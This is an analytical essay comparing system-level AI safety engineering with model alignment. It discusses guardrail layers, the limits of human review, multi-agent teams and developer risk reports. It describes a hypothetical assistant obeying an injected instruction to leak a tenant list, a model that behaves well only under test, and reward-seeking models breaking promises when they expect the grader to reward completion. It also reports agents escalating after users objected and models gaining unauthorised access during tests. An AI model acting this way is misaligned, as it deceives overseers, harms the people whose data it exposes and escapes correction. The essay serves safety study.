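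The layers are unlikely to be completely independent in practice. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the controls in their layered design as "partially independent". *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) adds that the evidence for today's layered guardrails comes mainly from testing, and that they rarely guarantee safety. The 0.1% figure is therefore a best case for layers of this quality, unless a later layer is especially good at catching what earlier ones miss.

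### Can people still do the checking?

A human reviewer seems promising as such a layer, because people and models often make different mistakes, but the reviewer has to notice the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but broke one of the requirements in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

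Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

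This result exposes a weakness in Xu's evaluator. The evaluator refers an answer to a person when confidence is low or sources conflict, but a silent defect may cause neither. A person who does review the answer may be just as confident in it. Random checks of answers the evaluator has approved would reveal some of these errors, as would tests written by someone who hasn't seen the agent's work.

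Reviewers may also get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely, and those who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. Some of the evidence comes from older automation research and from studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so a lasting loss of skill among people who oversee agents is less certain than short-term lapses in attention.

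Mitchell and colleagues also warn against treating approval as proof of quality. Xu's evaluator records how often people override the system, but a falling rate could mean that the answers are improving or that the reviewers are getting tired. A team can find out which by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, along with regular breaks, practice without AI, and asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the agent's. They agree that better logs and explanations help, but note that a tired reviewer may not read them.

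Most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and few studies examine what people do at work. In the programming experiment, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and none of the code was going to be used. Professionals might check more carefully when they are responsible for the result, or less carefully after months without a problem.

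Even a low detection rate can be valuable if the person finds what the other layers miss. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected between 12% and 26% of the agents' errors across three experiments. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person noticed when the results made no physical sense. In one case, the measurements stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed 0.01 mm steps, and an agent then corrected the code. The independence calculation gives a better result when layers differ in this way.

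A reviewer who notices an error also needs a way to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which interaction between people and agents failed. In 42 cases, people failed to stop an agent that had relatively little autonomy. The most common reason, in 25 of them, was that the agent continued or escalated after the user objected. A reviewer who can only send the agent another message therefore has weak control. The group's 2022 roadmap includes a switch for turning off the AI component, which gives stronger control as long as it works without the agent's cooperation and the reviewer can reach it before the action takes effect.

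## How does this differ from research on aligning models, and which objections hold?

The group first criticized mathematical methods for fairness and privacy, which the 2021 chapter described as too narrow and too remote from ordinary engineering. It later contrasted its approach with model alignment. Zhu put this most bluntly in a 2023 keynote: "Model Alignment != System Alignment" ("!=" means "does not equal" in programming).

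Software engineers and researchers who align models use the word "alignment" differently. Engineers call a system misaligned when it fails to meet its requirements, whatever the cause, according to Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues (2024) in *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models*. Of the 24 papers they analysed, 21 dealt with alignment in this sense or with reliability. A well-aligned model can therefore be part of a misaligned system, for instance if the system gives it last year's price list. A model with bad goals may do little harm if it can only sort photographs.

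Zhu's keynote also raised the question of whether people must fully understand a model before they can trust a system that contains it. People have often trusted other components without fully understanding them. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do. Zhu took a similar line in a May 2024 seminar at the University of Technology Sydney. Its abstract, in UTS's *Responsible AI Engineering*, includes a promise of system-level understanding "without necessarily perfecting the underlying AI models". But a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it, whereas a drug works the same way in a trial as it does at home.

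Software engineers were also unsure how much of their own discipline would carry over to AI. In *Can Software Engineering Harness the Benefits of Advanced AI?* (2022), Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University and Zhu discussed whether existing techniques could evolve to handle AI or whether engineers needed new ones. In *tl;dr* (2024), Kang and Shaw expect AI to bring new kinds of components, and perhaps to force engineers to rethink what they mean by correctness, but not to make software engineering irrelevant.

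### Two places to intervene

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" safety to mean work on the model, such as checking whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a system in the setting where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds.

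| | Model alignment | System-level approach |
|---|---|---|
| What can fail | The model's goals or behaviour | Any component, connection or human procedure, even if every part works as intended |
| Where people intervene | Training data, rewards and further training | Permissions, guardrails, interfaces, staffing and monitoring |
| What counts as evidence | Tests of the model in many situations, and study of its internal workings | Tests and records of the whole system in its setting |
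| Who is responsible | Mainly the model's developer | The developer, the system's builder and its operator, each for a part |

Suppose a letting agency has an AI assistant that reads incoming messages and drafts replies. A stranger's message contains an instruction to forward the list of tenants, and the model obeys. If the assistant can only write drafts, an employee sees the strange reply and deletes it. If it can also send email, it sends out the list within seconds. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the amount of harm depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

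Suppose the agency keeps the version that can send email but replaces only the model, and the new model behaves differently when tested. The agency's tests use invented tenants with unlikely names. The new model passes by refusing every planted instruction, so the agency has no reason to suspect it, but a week later it forwards the real list.

Testing failed here because it relied on the model behaving the same way in use as it had in testing. Withholding permission to send email would have protected the list from either model, even if nobody had discovered the fault. The system-level approach is strongest when it sets limits like this, but an assistant that can't send email saves the agency less work.

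### The case for the system level

In a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument to deliberate misuse. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, but its text can be identical to an honest reminder about a deadline. The harm is on the linked page, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A provider can also learn more about a user's intentions by reviewing hundreds of requests from one account than from any single request.

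Narayanan and Kapoor's title is broader than their argument. They say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to models that exploit flaws in their training rewards, and they accept that some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, is harmful in any context. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions support this reply.

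In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale (2025) criticise research on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They want researchers to imitate realistic attackers and test whole systems, because deployment creates new threats as well as new defences, such as banning malicious users. They also rank clear product safety specifications above abstract ethical principles. Xu's group starts from abstract ethical principles, though its verifiable ethical requirement is a way to turn them into specifications.

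These are arguments about where to look. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the model stays the same and the organisation around it changes. They gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the basic team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, who could not message one another.

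In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. If the program treats T patients, the budget requires

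[4,000T + 500(100 − T)] / 100 ≤ 1,000

which allows at most 14 treatments. A program within budget can therefore catch no more than half of the cases, whereas the safety goal requires 27. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

The team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company that has tested one agent knows little about how a team of the same agents will behave.

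Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team ran the complete program less often, discovered harm less often and were less likely to fix it, since each had its own part to finish. Averaged across the models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether the agents had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour after being told how each run had ended, which could have biased it, although it had to support its classifications with quotations.

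Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer with authority to change any part of the program. This raised the team's score on the sepsis task by 32 points. The remedy resembles the pattern catalogue's role-level accountability contract, applied to software agents instead of employees.

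The experiment is good evidence for the system-level approach, though all the models came from one company. It also shows that the approach relies on the model having good goals. The safety lead helped because the model made safer choices once it had responsibility for the whole program, but a model with bad goals would have gained authority over every file.

### A model that works against its safeguards

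That possibility is the most serious objection to the system-level view. Like the objections that follow, it is aimed at the general position, not at Xu's work in particular.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats the model as an unreliable component, which engineers are used to handling, and works backwards from possible harms to the safeguards that could prevent them. But an ordinary component's failures don't depend on whether anyone is checking, whereas a capable model with bad goals might look for an action the guardrails miss or write an explanation to persuade a tired reviewer. Measuring how often each guardrail misses ordinary mistakes would then give engineers the wrong failure rates, because the model would be deliberately choosing actions that could get through.

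The best reply is that a system can keep a model from doing damage without being smarter than it, by denying it the means. Ordinary software can withhold a password or block a network connection, however clever the model is. This works as long as the software has no exploitable flaw and the owner accepts a less useful agent. Many owners want agents because they can act unsupervised, so the reply gets weaker as agents take on more work.

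Training can also create a fault that no outer layer removes. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions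 of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. These were unfinished models, so the percentages don't describe a released product, but the difficulty is more general. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in a deployed system as a grader too, so a team that adds one may give such a model another grader to satisfy without learning what the model does when it believes nobody is monitoring. Further training may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards already gets full marks.

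A defender of the system-level view can answer that the system only has to limit the harm, even if the model stays flawed. The letting agency could check its network records to see whether the tenant list has left the office, however honest the model sounds. This works well for harms that leave a clear trace, but badly for something like slightly biased legal advice, where the reviewer would already need to know the right answer. A team that rents a model also can't usually repeat the experiment with the two copies, so it depends on the developer for this evidence.

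Developers' own safety cases rely on more than outer safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines claims about what the company's models can do, how well aligned they are and how well its safeguards would contain them. The report rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is both unknown and pervasive.

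The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

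Assurance based on limited capability stops being valid as models improve. The following month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. The misaligned-model objection therefore holds against relying on outer layers alone. Relying on alignment training alone is equally hard to defend, since METR's confidence didn't come mainly from that either.

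### Models that leave the system behind

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer's guardrails, account monitoring and off switch aren't included, and a fraudster can run the model without replacing them. An honest company can build its own safeguards, and the group's patterns are more useful to it than to a company that rents a model with some safeguards already in place.

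Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that the most important defences lie outside the developer's system. An email scanner, for example, can stop a phishing message whichever model wrote it. They propose judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. In an earlier collaboration, they found this risk to be low for automated detection of software flaws but substantial for intimate images made without consent. The finding about software flaws is now old, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests.

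The objection holds for safeguards that only the developer can operate. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that closed models have an advantage here, because a provider can monitor requests and identify misuse afterwards. They also acknowledge that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society. Model alignment doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who has the weights can weaken the model's refusals with further training.

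### How much belongs in the system?

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology agrees that safety is a property of systems, but thinks AI researchers define the system too narrowly. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report for defining a system as models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. He would also include users, operators, the people affected, work instructions and the organisation's aims. His argument draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose lessons he had already applied to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

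Dobbe's central claim is that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A highly accurate face recognition system can help its owner persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast needn't endanger an aircraft, because crews receive fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. The aviation example supports Zhu's suggestion that people can trust a system without a perfect model. The face recognition example is harder for engineers to address, because every component works and the harm comes from the system's purpose.

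This criticism applies less to Xu's group than to the report Dobbe was answering, because the group counts the people who operate a system as part of it, and its catalogue has governance patterns for whole industries. An ethics committee could reject a harmful purpose, but the organisation usually appoints the committee, and most of the patterns help an organisation build something it already wants to build. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron" and wants a decision not to use a general-purpose model at all to be a normal outcome of safety analysis.

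He also warns of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Because software is easy to add, teams under commercial pressure patch a faulty system with another layer instead of redesigning it. Many layers of guardrails could be a symptom of this if, for example, the team added a filter to protect data without first considering whether to remove the agent's access to it.

Engineers can reply that they must draw the boundary somewhere to test anything, and that widening it need not be expensive. Hong and colleagues tried this on an app that recommends walking trails. They used a language model to help list 20 groups with a stake in the app, including local businesses, and 145 losses those groups might suffer. They then derived 1,159 hazards from the losses for less than $2 and merged them into 50. One was that the app might send walkers into ecologically fragile areas.

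This answers the objection that a broad analysis is impractical, but not Dobbe's objection about power. No local business took part. The language model suggested what such businesses might care about, and the researchers chose three of the 50 hazards to work on. Dobbe's objection holds wherever the people who would suffer a harm have no say in whether it is listed.

### Where each approach needs the other

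Anthropic's four incidents show how hard it can be to assign a failure to one level. During cybersecurity tests by an outside partner, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. He says the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the statement back.

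A correct network setting would have prevented the intrusions whatever the model's goals, and so would a model that checked whether its targets were real and stopped when they were, even with the wrong setting. An investigator who asks only whether the setting or the model was at fault will probably fix one and leave the other unchanged.

These intrusions happened in testing, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objected that many policy proposals fail to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. A lifecycle approach can cover testing, but only if the team treats the test environment as a system that can cause harm.

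The investigation needed both kinds of expertise as well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. Good records made the search possible, but Anthropic nearly missed a case because its inventory of them was incomplete. It also had to work out why the models had acted as they did, which is a question for alignment research.
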